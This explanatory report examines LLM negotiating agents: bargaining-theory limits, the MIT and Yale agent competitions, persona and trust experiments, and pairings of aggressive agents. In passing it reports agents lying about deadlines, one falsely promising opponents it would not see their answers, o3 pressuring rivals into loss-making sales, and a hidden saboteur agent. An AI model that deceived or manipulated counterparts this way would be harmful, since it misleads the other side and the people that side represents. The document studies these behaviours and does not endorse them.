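With uniform values, the procedure has an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by departing alone. In it, a seller with value c asks for 2c/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12. The seller's price is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 1/4 and 11/12. Raising a bid b slightly wins some extra deals, each worth v − b to the buyer. It also raises the price by half the increase in every deal the buyer would have won anyway, and the number of those is proportional to b − 1/4. The best bid balances the two effects:

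v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12

The same reasoning gives the seller's strategy. The buyer's bid reaches the seller's price only when:

2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, or v − c ≥ 1/4

When each side chooses its best strategy, the buyer and seller trade only if the buyer values the item at least $25 more than the seller does. A buyer who values the item at $100 would bid $75, while a seller who values it at $80 would ask for $78.33, so they would miss a deal with a $20 surplus.

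Setting m = 1/4 in the formulas for safety margins gives the size of this loss. The agents close 9/16 of the good deals, or about 56%. Their average surplus is 1/6 − 1/32 + 1/192 = 9/64, which is 84% of the possible 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no equilibrium of any voluntary procedure yields a higher average surplus in this example. Under these assumptions, self-interested agents therefore cannot avoid losing about 16% of the possible surplus, whether or not anyone hardens them.

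Two fixed $10 margins lost only 10.4%, which is consistent with the theorem because those margins are not an equilibrium. A buyer with a high value could gain by bidding even lower. Agents can also beat the 84% if they report their true values, as two agents working for the same company might.

Self-interested agents can realise far less than 84% of the surplus. *Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989) found that the same procedure has many other equilibria, some of which realise none of it. People seem to avoid the worst equilibria. In the eight laboratory experiments of *The Sealed Bid Mechanism*, participants captured a large portion of the surplus and behaved broadly as the 84% equilibrium predicts.

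The theorem also doesn't apply to every negotiation. According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, if the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest, a fixed price between the two closes every deal. Liang and Xu's agents similarly knew that a good deal existed, so their very high agreement rate is consistent with the theorem. Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that efficient trade can also be possible when the two sides are sufficiently averse to risk. According to Core2Learn, the average loss per trader shrinks towards zero as more buyers and sellers join a market.

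The unavoidable loss can be much smaller than 16% in practice, as it was in Larsen's estimates for used cars. A developer whose agents miss many good deals should therefore check the agents' price limits before assuming the theorem makes those losses unavoidable.

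## Do tough instructions lose more than they win?

Tough instructions make an agent bargain harder without changing its price limit. This may win a better price, but it may also drive the other side away.

Two large experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether tough negotiators lose more from missed deals than they gain from better terms. In a competition run by researchers at MIT, friendly agents earned more than cold ones because they closed more deals. In a tournament run by researchers at Yale, the model that opened with the most extreme asking prices got the best terms and also closed the most deals.

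### The MIT competition

Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* describes a February 2025 competition in which 278 entrants from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In the preliminary round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. Each agent faced every other agent in both roles, for a total of 180,098 negotiations across the two rounds.

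The buyer and seller of the chair could always both gain from a deal. The seller could return it to a store for $40, and the buyer could get a similar one there for $120, so a sale created a surplus of $80. The agents closed 68% of these negotiations. With impasses counted as zero, agents gained an average of $27.64 each, so a pair gained about $55 of the available $80 and lost the other $25 to impasses.

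The two contracts covered several issues, and the organisers scored them in points. An impasse gave each side 500 points, or 1,000 together. A deal gave the two sides a combined total of about 4,300 points for the employment contract and about 5,500 for the rental contract, yet the agents reached a deal in only 69% of the employment negotiations and 63% of the rental negotiations.

To measure style, the organisers had GPT-4.5 rate each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and separately for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness and empathy, while dominance meant pressing one's own interests, for example with an ambitious opening price or a reminder that one can buy elsewhere. Instructions could score high on both. One of the organisers also rated a fifth of the instruction sets by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

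The organisers then ran regressions, which estimate how an outcome changes with one score while the other stays the same. For the probability p of a deal, the equation was:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × warmth + c × dominance

The warmth coefficient b was 0.02 for the table and 0.01 for the other three negotiations, and all four were clearly above zero. If a cold agent closes 60% of its chair negotiations, the equation predicts that an agent with 50 more points of warmth would close about 71%. The organisers published the coefficient to only two decimals, so the prediction without rounding could be anywhere from 66% to 76%.

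The dominance coefficient c did not differ significantly from zero in any of the four negotiations (0.004 for the table, 0.003 for the chair, −0.001 for the employment contract and −0.002 for the rental contract). Walsh reports that aggressive agents were more likely to end in an impasse, but the regressions suggest that this was because they were cold, since dominance alone made no clear difference.

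Some evidence points the other way. When the organisers included both agents' scores in the equation, the second agent's dominance lowered the deal rate in the negotiation over the table, though not in the other three. More dominant agents also had longer conversations, by about two messages for every 50 points of dominance, and longer conversations ended in an impasse more often.

Similar regressions for the agents' earnings separate the terms of each deal from the number of deals. The table shows the differences associated with 50 extra points on each score, with a dash where the difference was not statistically significant.

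| Negotiation | Deal rate | Warmth: gain per deal | Warmth: gain per negotiation | Dominance: gain per deal | Dominance: gain per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | −$6 | +$6 | – | – |
| Chair | 68% | – | +$3 | +$4 | +$3 |
| Employment | 69% | −33 points | +112 points | +28 points | – |
| Rental | 63% | −90 points | +226 points | – | – |

Warm agents accepted worse terms in three of the four negotiations, but they closed enough extra deals to earn more overall in all four. Dominant agents got better terms for the chair and the employment contract, but with impasses included, their earnings were clearly higher only for the chair.

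Warmth helped the other side even more than it helped the agent's owner. In the chair negotiation, 50 more points of warmth went with a gain of about $3.00 for the owner and $4.50 for the opponent. For the rental contract, the gains were about 230 and 325 points. Making an agent colder therefore tends to reduce the two sides' combined gain. Dominance mostly moved money from one side to the other. In the chair negotiation, 50 more points of dominance went with about $3.00 more for the owner and $2.50 less for the opponent.

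These averages cover very different agents, whose individual deal rates for the chair ranged from 40% to 86%. The two scores together explained no more than 1% of the variation in earnings between negotiations.

Many entrants hardened their agents anyway. After the preliminary round, they learned how their agents had performed and could rewrite the instructions. Among the 157 entrants the organisers tracked across both rounds, on average warmth fell and dominance rose.

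### The Art of the Deal and Therapist 2.0

One entrant's agent, "The Art of the Deal", scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance. Its instructions were to make extreme demands, lie about deadlines, attack the other side's arguments and never settle. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from it, and it reached so many impasses that it struggled to claim value.

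In a chair negotiation that the organisers published, this agent was the seller. It asked for $150, came down to $140 and would go no lower. The buyer's last offer was $120, the price of a similar chair in the store. Accepting would have given the agent the entire $80 surplus, but it called the offer laughable, and the buyer left for the store.

"Therapist 2.0" scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Its instructions were to build rapport, ask questions and make the other side feel understood. They also included opening with an extreme price, ignoring the first offer it received, keeping its own limit secret and offering something extra before walking away. MIT Sloan reports that it did well at closing deals and claiming value.

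In its published chair negotiation, Therapist 2.0 also started at $150. It then asked for $135, $130 and $128 before selling the chair for $126 with a small cushion. The buyer could have paid $120 at the store, so this was a bad deal for them unless the cushion was worth at least $6.

The two sellers opened at the same price. Therapist 2.0 came down by $24 in four steps, while The Art of the Deal came down by $10 and stopped. They faced different buyers, and two transcripts cannot show what caused the outcomes, but the opening price alone didn't prevent a sale.

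Warmth without dominance can cost a seller money. "Mr. Nice Guy", with 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance, opened at $100 and sold the chair for $80 to a buyer who could have paid up to $120. It got half the surplus.

Another entrant's instructions were one line telling the agent to be the worst negotiator possible. That agent scored 0 on both scales, including dominance, but in its published negotiation it asked for $200 and never moved, so it was firmer than The Art of the Deal. GPT-4.5 rated the wording of the instructions, which doesn't always show how an agent will bargain.

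The most successful agents didn't depend on a hostile tone. The overall winner, NegoMate, had to rank its goals, set a walk-away point and plan its concessions before bargaining. It earned the most points in the contract negotiations, and its opponents rated the experience second highest. Inject+Voss, which came second in value claimed, asked opponents to list their offers up to their best and final one, and falsely promised that it would not see the answers.

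### The Yale tournament

Bergemann and colleagues had five models bargain in every possible pairing and in both roles, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. All five had the same fairly tough instructions, which were to open aggressively, use pressure, make smaller and smaller concessions, and be ready to leave. The tournament therefore compares how well different models carried out the same advice. No agents negotiated without the advice, so the results can't show what the advice itself gained or lost.

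The table covers the 400 listings for which a good deal existed, averaged over all opponents. The surplus shares count only completed deals.

| Model | Deal rate as buyer | Surplus share as buyer | Deal rate as seller | Surplus share as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 98.0% | 47.2% | 95.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 44.9% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.0% | 34.1% | 95.2% | 57.7% |
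| DeepSeek-V3 | about 94% | 35.1% | about 92% | 49.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4% | 24.3% | 94.9% | 57.6% |

Sellers generally took more of the surplus than buyers, probably because the seller always named the first price.

As a seller, o3 opened at an average of 3.04 times its reservation price, while the other four models opened at 1.97 to 2.14 times theirs. But o3 also made the largest concessions. In deals that closed, o3 gave up an average of 55% of the gap between its current price and its reservation price with each new offer, compared with 43% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

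Suppose the seller's minimum is $100. At these rates, a seller like o3 would open at $304 and then ask for $192, $141 and $119. A seller that opened at $205, near the middle of the other models' range, and conceded like Gemini 2.5 Pro would ask for $160, $134 and then also about $119. The higher opening gave o3 more room to find out what each buyer would pay, and its large concessions still brought it to a price most buyers could accept. It took 88.4% of the surplus from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 67.7% from a copy of itself.

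A seller needs several rounds to come down from such a high opening. The tournament allowed ten, and o3's negotiations lasted between six and seven on average. With a limit of two or three rounds, o3 might have lost many deals with the same opening.

Slower concessions can lose deals, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results show. It closed 91.7% of the good deals, the lowest rate of any seller, while GPT-4.1 closed 95.2%. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 72.6% of the surplus in each deal, compared with 57.7% for GPT-4.1. Multiplying the deal rate by the share gives 66.6% of the available surplus for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.9% for GPT-4.1. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have closed as few as 76% of the good deals and still matched GPT-4.1. Its owner came out ahead, but the extra missed deals left buyers and sellers as a group worse off.

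A modest opening price didn't guarantee more deals. DeepSeek-V3 opened lowest of the five sellers, at 1.97 times its reservation price, but had nearly the lowest deal rate and the smallest share.

Gemini 2.5 Flash closed the fewest deals as a buyer, even though it conceded fastest. Each of its new offers gave up 67% of the distance to its limit, compared with 47% for o3. Bergemann and colleagues link its low deal rate to impatience, since its negotiations as a buyer lasted only 5.72 rounds and more of them ended with one side walking away. As a seller, the same model closed 94.9% of the good deals, so it wasn't a poor negotiator in general.

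Some of o3's pressure was harmful. In the 200 listings where no good deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold to o3 at a loss 11.5% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 9.5% of the time. Those sales may have made money for o3's owner, but the seller lost more than the owner gained.

### What reconciles the two results

Opening aggressively is different from refusing to concede. The Art of the Deal and o3 both asked for far more than they needed, but o3 then made large concessions. An agent can still do this if its instructions cover only the opening price, but not if they tell it never to settle.

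Bargaining hard on price is also different from being cold. The MIT organisers counted ambitious openings and reminders about alternatives as dominance, which had no clear effect on how often agents reached a deal. The Yale instructions would probably have scored high on that scale, but they also called for professionalism. A high deal rate for o3 is therefore compatible with the MIT results. The MIT finding against coldness is about insults and indifference to the other side, which the Yale tournament didn't measure.

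The third difference is the skill of the models. GPT-4o-mini missed about a third of the good deals for the chair. If the average agent had closed all of them on the same terms, its gain would have risen by 45%, from $27.64 to $40. As a seller, o3 closed 95.6% of its good deals, so closing the rest would have raised its earnings by less than 5%. An agent that closes nearly every deal has more to gain from better terms than from a friendlier tone, which helps most when an agent often drives people away.

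A stronger model may also apply tough advice more sensibly. If it is told to open high and hold firm, it may still concede when the other side is about to leave, while a weaker model might keep following the instruction. Neither experiment tested this, because the MIT competition used only one model and the Yale tournament used only one set of instructions.

Both sets of results about style are correlations. Nobody randomly assigned warmth to the MIT agents, and the people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. Therapist 2.0, for example, had to ask about the other side's alternatives and offer something extra before leaving, and either instruction could have saved deals without any friendliness. The organisers found that agents expressing more gratitude closed more deals, but agents often thank each other because they have just reached a deal.

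The five Yale models differ in many ways besides how high they open. Bergemann and colleagues calculated concession rates only from deals that closed, which leaves out the failed negotiations, where slow concessions might have done the most damage. Their separate training experiments, in which small models learned to hold out for better terms and closed fewer deals, are closer to a test of cause and effect.

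### What happens when only the persona changes

Another experiment did change the instructions and hold the rest constant. Eom and Khandwekar (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, had copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash bargain over 12 items from Craigslist, an American classified-ads site. Half of the negotiations were in English and half in Korean. In half of each group, the seller was told it needed cash quickly.

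The buyer had one of three personas. The cooperative buyer was told to reach a deal quickly and concede readily. The headstrong buyer was told to hold to its target price and concede slowly, and only when it seemed necessary to save the deal. The neutral buyer got a target price and no advice on style. Each combination ran three times per item, which produced 430 usable negotiations.

Agreement was 52.5% in English and 77.3% in Korean. The personas account for most of the pattern:

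| Buyer's persona | Agreement in English | Agreement in Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral | 25.0% | 73.6% |
| Headstrong | 34.0% | 59.7% |

The headstrong persona closed far fewer deals than the cooperative one in both languages, but in English it closed slightly more than the neutral persona. When the seller had no need for cash, 32 of the 36 English negotiations with a neutral buyer broke down, and in 28 of them the buyer walked away. It typically left within eight turns because it treated its target price as a hard limit. The headstrong instruction allowed the buyer to go past its target to save a deal, which may be why it closed more deals. But when the seller didn't need cash, 28% of headstrong buyers' negotiations in each language were still unresolved at the 16-turn limit.

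These failures may not be missed deals. Each agent had a private target price, and the buyer's was below the seller's, so at least one of them had to go past its target to agree. Eom and Khandwekar didn't set reservation prices, which would have specified how far each agent could go and still gain. If the targets were true limits, no good deal existed and the neutral buyers were right to leave. The agreement rates show how willing the agents were to give up their targets, and interpreting them as gains or losses requires an assumption about the item's value.

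Suppose the buyer's target is $70, the seller's is $100, and the item is actually worth $110 to the buyer. Applying the study's agreement rates and average prices to this item gives the buyer's average gain per negotiation, with zero for no deal:

| Language and seller | Cooperative buyer | Neutral buyer | Headstrong buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no urgency | $12 | $4 | $3 |
| English, seller needs cash | $17 | $14 | $16 |
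| Korean, no urgency | $18 | $16 | $10 |
| Korean, seller needs cash | $27 | $38 | $36 |

Being headstrong left this buyer worse off when the seller was in no hurry. In English, the cooperative buyer paid about $98, almost the seller's full target, but it always got the item. The headstrong buyer paid about $91 when it got the item, which happened only 14% of the time. When a Korean-speaking seller needed cash, the headstrong buyer paid about $71, closed 92% of its negotiations and did much better overall than the cooperative one.

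The comparison depends on the item's assumed value. If it were worth only $100, each missed purchase would cost the buyer less, and the headstrong buyer would also beat the cooperative one in English when the seller needed cash. Some of the average prices come from only four or five deals, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

Buyers opened at nearly the same prices in English and Korean, but Korean-speaking sellers then came down further, by about a third of the gap between the two targets. They also used polite wording to soften 11.7% of their refusals and counteroffers, compared with 3.6% in English. Tone and concessions changed together, so the experiment can't show whether the politeness helped close deals. The translated instructions may also have sounded less strict than the originals.

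When Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, the agreement rate was 34.7% in English and 48.6% in Korean. In both languages the cooperative buyer closed the most deals, followed by the headstrong buyer and then the neutral one. A developer who wants a firm agent therefore can't assume that giving it only a target price is the safer choice, or that an instruction tested in one language will work the same way in another.

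### What toughness does between people

In experiments with people, friendliness also affects the number of deals differently from their terms. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) reviews several of these experiments. In one, by Jeong, Minson and colleagues, negotiators who communicated warmly while haggling over price got worse economic results. In another, by Kopelman, Rosette and Thompson, negotiators who deliberately showed positive emotion were more likely to close a deal and to gain concessions. Similarly, the warm MIT agents accepted worse terms but reached agreement more often.

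Barry and Friedman found that agreeable and outgoing people did worse when one side's gain was the other's loss, but not when the two sides could trade concessions across several issues. The MIT results don't fit this pattern neatly, because warm agents did worse per deal in both the table sale, where price was the only issue, and the rental contract, which had several.

A show of anger can win concessions, but in experiments by Sinaceur and Tiedens it worked only on people with poor alternatives. Curhan, one of the MIT organisers, similarly says in Walsh's article that a party with very poor alternatives may put up with cold treatment because it would lose too much by leaving. The chair buyers could buy one at a store for $120, so they had little reason to tolerate The Art of the Deal. The headstrong buyers in Eom and Khandwekar's experiment did best against sellers who needed money quickly.

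Bergemann and colleagues cite research on eBay's Best Offer system in which more patient human buyers also got lower prices. They also describe software agents that Green and Plunkett trained on past eBay negotiations. Those agents outperformed human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer, much as o3 did.

A tough negotiator can also lose later business. According to Vaccaro and Curhan, people who felt better about one negotiation tended to get better economic results in the next, although their success sometimes made them overconfident. The MIT competition scored each negotiation separately, and no agent could remember how an opponent had treated it. A company that bargains with the same suppliers every month could lose more from a hostile agent than those scores reflect.

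## What does distrust of the other side's messages cost?

A developer can also harden an agent by telling it to discount or ignore what the other side says about its costs, deadlines or alternatives. This protects the agent from lies, such as the false urgency and made-up procedures that Wang and colleagues' attackers relied on, but the agent also loses any true information in the messages.

One way messages can help two agents is by showing that a deal is possible. A buyer who sees only a $150 asking price may leave, but has a reason to keep bargaining after learning that the seller would take $95.

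Messages can also show which terms each side cares about. Suppose a buyer asks for early delivery and later payment. Early delivery is worth $12 to the buyer and costs the seller $2, while later payment is worth $2 to the buyer and costs the seller $12. If the seller goes halfway on both requests, the buyer gains $7 and the seller loses $7, so there is no net gain. If the seller agrees only to early delivery, the buyer gains $12 and the seller loses $2, and they can share the $10 net gain by adjusting the price. They are much more likely to find that deal if they tell each other what matters to them.

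### When a costless claim carries information

Economists call a claim cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and the listener can't verify it. A seller's statement that it can't go below $95 is cheap talk. If buyers believed the claim, every seller would make it, whatever the seller's real cost, and buyers would then have no reason to believe it.

Farrell and Gibbons showed in *Cheap Talk Can Matter in Bargaining* (1989) that what parties say before they bargain can carry information even though nobody can check it. In their model, a buyer and a seller each say whether they are keen to trade before they submit sealed prices. A party that admits to being keen can expect a worse price, but it makes serious bargaining more likely. A buyer who values the item highly has more to lose if bargaining never starts, so it says it is keen, while a buyer who values it less protects its price by not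 saying so. The buyer's message therefore partly reveals how much it values the item.

Talk doesn't remove the losses that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable. Talking and then bidding is also a bargaining procedure, so their 84% ceiling in the example with uniform values still applies.

Claims about priorities are often easier to believe than claims about price. A seller gains if the buyer overestimates the seller's costs. But a buyer who needs early delivery usually gains by saying so, because otherwise the seller may offer a concession the buyer doesn't want. Claims about priorities can still be false, since a buyer might pretend to care about later payment in order to drop that demand in exchange for something else.

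### An honest seller who loses the sale

Suppose a buyer values an item at $100, and the seller says that its cost is $95. If the claim is false, the cost is $80. The buyer can make one final offer. Offering $96 always closes the deal and gives the buyer a gain of $4. Offering $81 would give the buyer $19, but only a lying seller would accept it. If p is the probability that the claim is true, the buyer does better by offering $81 when:

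19 × (1 − p) > 4, or p < 15/19 ≈ 0.79

A buyer who thinks the claim is less than 79% likely to be true should therefore hold out for $81. Every deal with an honest seller then fails, although each would have created a surplus of $5. If the claim is 70% likely to be true, the average results are:

| | Buyer offers $96 | Buyer offers $81 |
|---|---|---|
| Deal rate | 100% | 30% |
| Buyer's average gain | $4.00 | $5.70 |
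| Seller's average gain | $5.50 | $0.30 |
| Both sides together | $9.50 | $6.00 |

Distrust is rational for the buyer, who earns $1.70 more by holding out, but it costs the two sides $3.50 combined. An honest seller can't overcome this distrust by repeating its claim, because a liar would do the same.

If the buyer can make more than one offer, it could start at $81 and go up to $96 if the seller refuses. This saves the deal with the honest seller, as long as the seller hasn't left. But a liar who expects the higher offer will also refuse $81, so the buyer loses much of the gain from distrust.

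Distrust raises a buyer's profit only if enough sellers lie. Suppose half of all sellers have a cost of $95 and always say so, while the other half have a cost of $80. A buyer who believes every claim offers $1 more than the stated cost. A buyer who ignores every claim offers everyone $81 and earns $9.50 on average.

If no seller lies, the trusting buyer averages $11.50 per negotiation. Ignoring messages then costs the buyer $2.00 and the two sides together $2.50. If all the low-cost sellers claim a cost of $95, the trusting buyer averages $4.00, which is $5.50 less than a buyer who ignores messages. Trusting messages and ignoring them earn the buyer the same amount when about 27% of the low-cost sellers lie.

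A developer rarely knows that percentage, and it probably varies a lot between counterparts. Several model sellers in Shah and colleagues' house sale revealed their minimum price early, while The Art of the Deal had instructions to lie about deadlines.

### Bargaining without messages

Removing messages is one way to estimate their value. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu repeated their 2,160 supply-chain negotiations with the same nine models, but let them exchange only numerical offers and decisions to accept or reject.

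| | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 98.9% | 96.4% |
| Share of surplus captured, before any cost of delay | 95.4% | 92.8% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.98 | 3.15 |

The share of negotiations that ended in an impasse more than tripled, but only from 1.1% to 3.6%. The agreement rate and the surplus fell by similar amounts, so the extra impasses probably account for most of the lost surplus. The strongest models dropped only from 98.9% of the surplus to 98.3%, while the weakest group dropped from 91.0% to 87.7%.

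Messages had less to add in this experiment than they might elsewhere, because the agents already knew that a profitable deal existed and their offers revealed much of the rest. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for an average of 77.8 units and those with low demand asked for 41.6, so a seller could learn a lot from the quantity requested without trusting the buyer's messages.

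Some high-demand buyers tried to mislead the seller by pretending that their demand was low, which may get them a better price. Liang and Xu classified the buyers' reasoning turn by turn and found that high-demand buyers imitated low-demand ones in an average of 13.8% of their turns, while low-demand buyers tried to signal their true demand in 64.7% of theirs. The two types were equally common, so roughly four in five attempts to look like a low-demand buyer were honest. A seller that ignored all these attempts would have discarded mostly true information.

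Messages mattered even less in TERMS-Bench. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, the strong models' agreement rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The models' share of the surplus rose slightly against five of the six types of simulated counterpart.

The benchmark's main experiment helps explain why. Some simulated counterparts write messages that reflect their real bargaining stance, while others write messages that reveal little. All 13 models captured less surplus from the counterparts with informative messages. The difference ranged from 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 7.2 for GPT-5.5 and was statistically significant for nine models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models reacted badly to pressure and conceded too much when the other side sounded warm. When a warm counterpart really was willing to concede, the models should have asked for more.

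The penalty shrank for all eleven models that the researchers also tested on real Amazon products. Knowing a product's usual price may have made the models less sensitive to tone.

These results suggest that an agent haggling over a price can ignore the other side's tone without losing deals, but they don't show that it can safely ignore everything the other side says. The simulator's messages only describe moves it has already chosen, so they can't contain a new proposal. The agent's words also don't affect whether the simulator accepts an offer, so an agent can't save a deal by explaining its costs, as an honest seller might try with a real buyer.

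### Five parties and a saboteur

The agents in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* had good reason to be distrustful, because one of the five parties was secretly a saboteur that wanted the negotiation to fail. They were negotiating a project with five issues, such as its budget and location, and each issue had four options. A package needed four of the five votes to pass, counting its proposer's.

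Each game had 1,024 possible packages, and between seven and ten of them gave every honest party more than it would get without a deal. The four honest parties could pass any of these without the saboteur, and they had 15 rounds to do so. The same five parties played 20 games in a row, each with a new project.

In some versions, each agent kept a private trust score between 0 and 1 for every other party and updated it after each game. No other information carried over between games. The researchers also tested agents with no trust scores, agents whose scores stayed at 0.5 for everyone, and agents with random scores. All agents with scores were told how to use them. The table shows how often the parties agreed, and each figure is based on 200 games. The learned scores are those for which the model chose its own criteria.

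| Model and honest parties | No scores | All scores fixed at 0.5 | Random scores | Learned scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, two hard bargainers | 47.0% | 41.5% | 46.5% | 47.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, one hard bargainer | 36.5% | 31.0% | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, two hard bargainers | 41.5% | 36.5% | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast, one hard bargainer | 45.5% | 49.0% | 55.5% | 68.5% |

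Fixing every score at 0.5 lowered agreement by 5.0 to 5.5 percentage points in three of the four settings and raised it by 3.5 in the fourth. Each rate has a margin of error of roughly 6 to 11 points, so differences of this size could be due to chance. The prompt described 0.5 as the starting point for an agent with no information, so that score didn't mean distrust.

The instructions may explain some of the drop. They encouraged agents to accept reasonable deals from parties with high scores and to doubt the motives of parties with low scores. When everyone had a score of 0.5, there was no trusted party whose offers agents were encouraged to accept.

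Another test comes closer to measuring distrust. The researchers started Grok's scores at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and then let the model update them. With two hard bargainers, the agreement rate was 51.5% for the suspicious agents, which started at 0.1, and 53.5% for the other two groups. The suspicious agents also identified the saboteur 14 percentage points more often than those that started at 0.9. In this setting, initial distrust seems to have lowered the agreement rate only slightly when agents could revise it.

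Accurate trust scores alone didn't lead to many agreements. By the fifth game with two hard bargainers, agents gave the saboteur their lowest score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments, depending on the model and scoring method. But unless agents were told how to use the scores, no version reached agreement significantly more often than agents without scores.

Many games failed by one vote. An honest party proposed a package that was good for all four honest parties, but one hard bargainer voted against it along with the saboteur. With two hard bargainers, this happened in about 90% of failed games for Gemini agents with trust scores and in up to 48% of failed games for Grok. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognised in only 0.8% of cases that the saboteur's rejection made its own vote decisive.

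To separate the quality of the trust scores from how agents used them, the researchers gave Grok agents the instructions along with scores that earlier agents had formed without them. One instruction was for proposers to treat the saboteur's vote as lost and satisfy everyone else. With one hard bargainer, agreement rose by 16.5 to 30.5 percentage points, although the scores were the same. The instructions helped Gemini much less. It ignored or overrode its trust scores in 74% to 94% of the votes where its refusal decided the outcome.

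Distrust also affected how agents voted on offers that would have benefited them. They accepted 46% to 58% of such offers from parties they trusted, but only 19% to 42% from parties they distrusted. A package was worth the same to a voter no matter who proposed it, so a low opinion of the proposer wasn't in itself a reason to refuse. The distrusted proposer was usually the saboteur. But when Gemini used a fixed scoring rubric, only 27% to 30% of its votes on distrusted parties' offers were on the saboteur's, and most were on offers from honest hard bargainers.

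### Do single-price games understate the cost?

When price is the only issue, both sides have an obvious reason to lie, and they can learn much from each other's offers. When they negotiate several terms, they have more to learn and more reason to be truthful about some of it. Price-only games like TERMS-Bench could therefore make distrust look less harmful than it is in contract negotiations.

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) tested how much agents gain from knowing each other's priorities. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, warranty and trade-in value. Depending on the trial, neither, one or both agents received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. The researchers supplied accurate summaries, so the agents didn't have to rely on each other's honesty.

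Each agent's result is on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is its ideal contract. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | Total | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
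| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both sides raised their total by only about 5%. Informing the seller alone helped the buyer and hurt the seller. These results appear to cover only completed deals. If so, counting each impasse as zero lowers the total from about 0.95 when neither side is informed to 0.87 when only the seller is. The rise in impasses from 13% to 22% could be chance, given so few negotiations.

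The agents understood the information but bargained badly with it. By the middle of a negotiation, informed buyers identified the seller's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy. But when agents gave the other side something it wanted, they usually got nothing they valued in return. The final price depended much more on the first price proposed than on how much either side cared about price.

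In another experiment, Cosentino and colleagues measured how far each deal was from the nearest contract that neither side could improve on without hurting the other. Giving both agents the summaries reduced the average distance from 0.084 to 0.053, but the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 5% to 13%. The researchers then required agents with the summaries to name a concession and a demand before every offer. This brought deals no closer to such contracts, and 20% of negotiations ended without a deal.

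These small gains don't prove that ignoring messages does little harm when several terms are at stake. Even the agents without summaries could read each other's messages, and they worked out some of the other side's priorities during the conversation. An agent that ignored messages would lose that knowledge too. A model that was better at trading one term for another would also lose more by ignoring what the other side wants.

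These experiments don't measure how many good deals an agent would lose with honest counterparts if it were told to distrust them, and no other published test of this has turned up. The no-message tests stop both sides from sending messages, which is a bigger change than making one side sceptical, and the trust study always includes a saboteur.

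## Why do two hardened agents fail to agree, and how often?

A hardened agent can still close most of its deals if the other side gives way. When two hardened agents meet, both may refuse to give way and miss a deal that each would have reached with a softer partner. Measuring this effect requires testing four pairings: two soft agents, two hardened agents, and the two mixed pairings, with the hardened agent on one side or the other.

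Zhou, Chen and Li (November 2026) tested all four in *Sharing the Road*. Two copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model from 2025, bargained over how to divide a road between autonomous and human-driven vehicles. In each round, one agent publicly claimed a share and then the other did. If the two claims added up to 100% or less, each side got what it had claimed. Otherwise they tried again, for up to five rounds, and every extra round cut the value of the final shares by 10%.

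After five rounds without agreement, the software divided the road in proportion to the traffic on each side, when it was worth about 66% of its original value. Both sides would have done better by agreeing to the same division in the first round, so every impasse was a missed deal.

Aggressive agents were told to get as much of the road as possible, even at the other side's expense, while fair agents were told to find a division that was fair to both. In half of the negotiations, the agents also received general facts about traffic, for example that human drivers need more space between vehicles. Each agreement rate below covers 135 negotiations.

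| Aggressive agents | With traffic facts | Without traffic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 99.26% | 100% |
| Human-driven side only | 83.70% | 85.93% |
| Autonomous side only | 54.81% | 70.37% |
| Both | 31.85% | 29.63% |

With traffic facts, an aggressive agent on only the human-driven side lowered the agreement rate by about 16 percentage points, and one on only the autonomous side lowered it by 44. Two aggressive agents lowered it by 67, 7 points more than the two separate drops combined, but that difference could be chance. Without the facts, the separate drops were 14 and 30 points, but two aggressive agents lowered the rate by 70. About 27 points of that drop came from pairing them.

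The traffic facts mattered most when the human-driven side was the fair one. Its agent used them to argue that safety required a larger share. The division it considered fair therefore left less room for an aggressive opponent, so even a sincere attempt at fairness could help cause an impasse.

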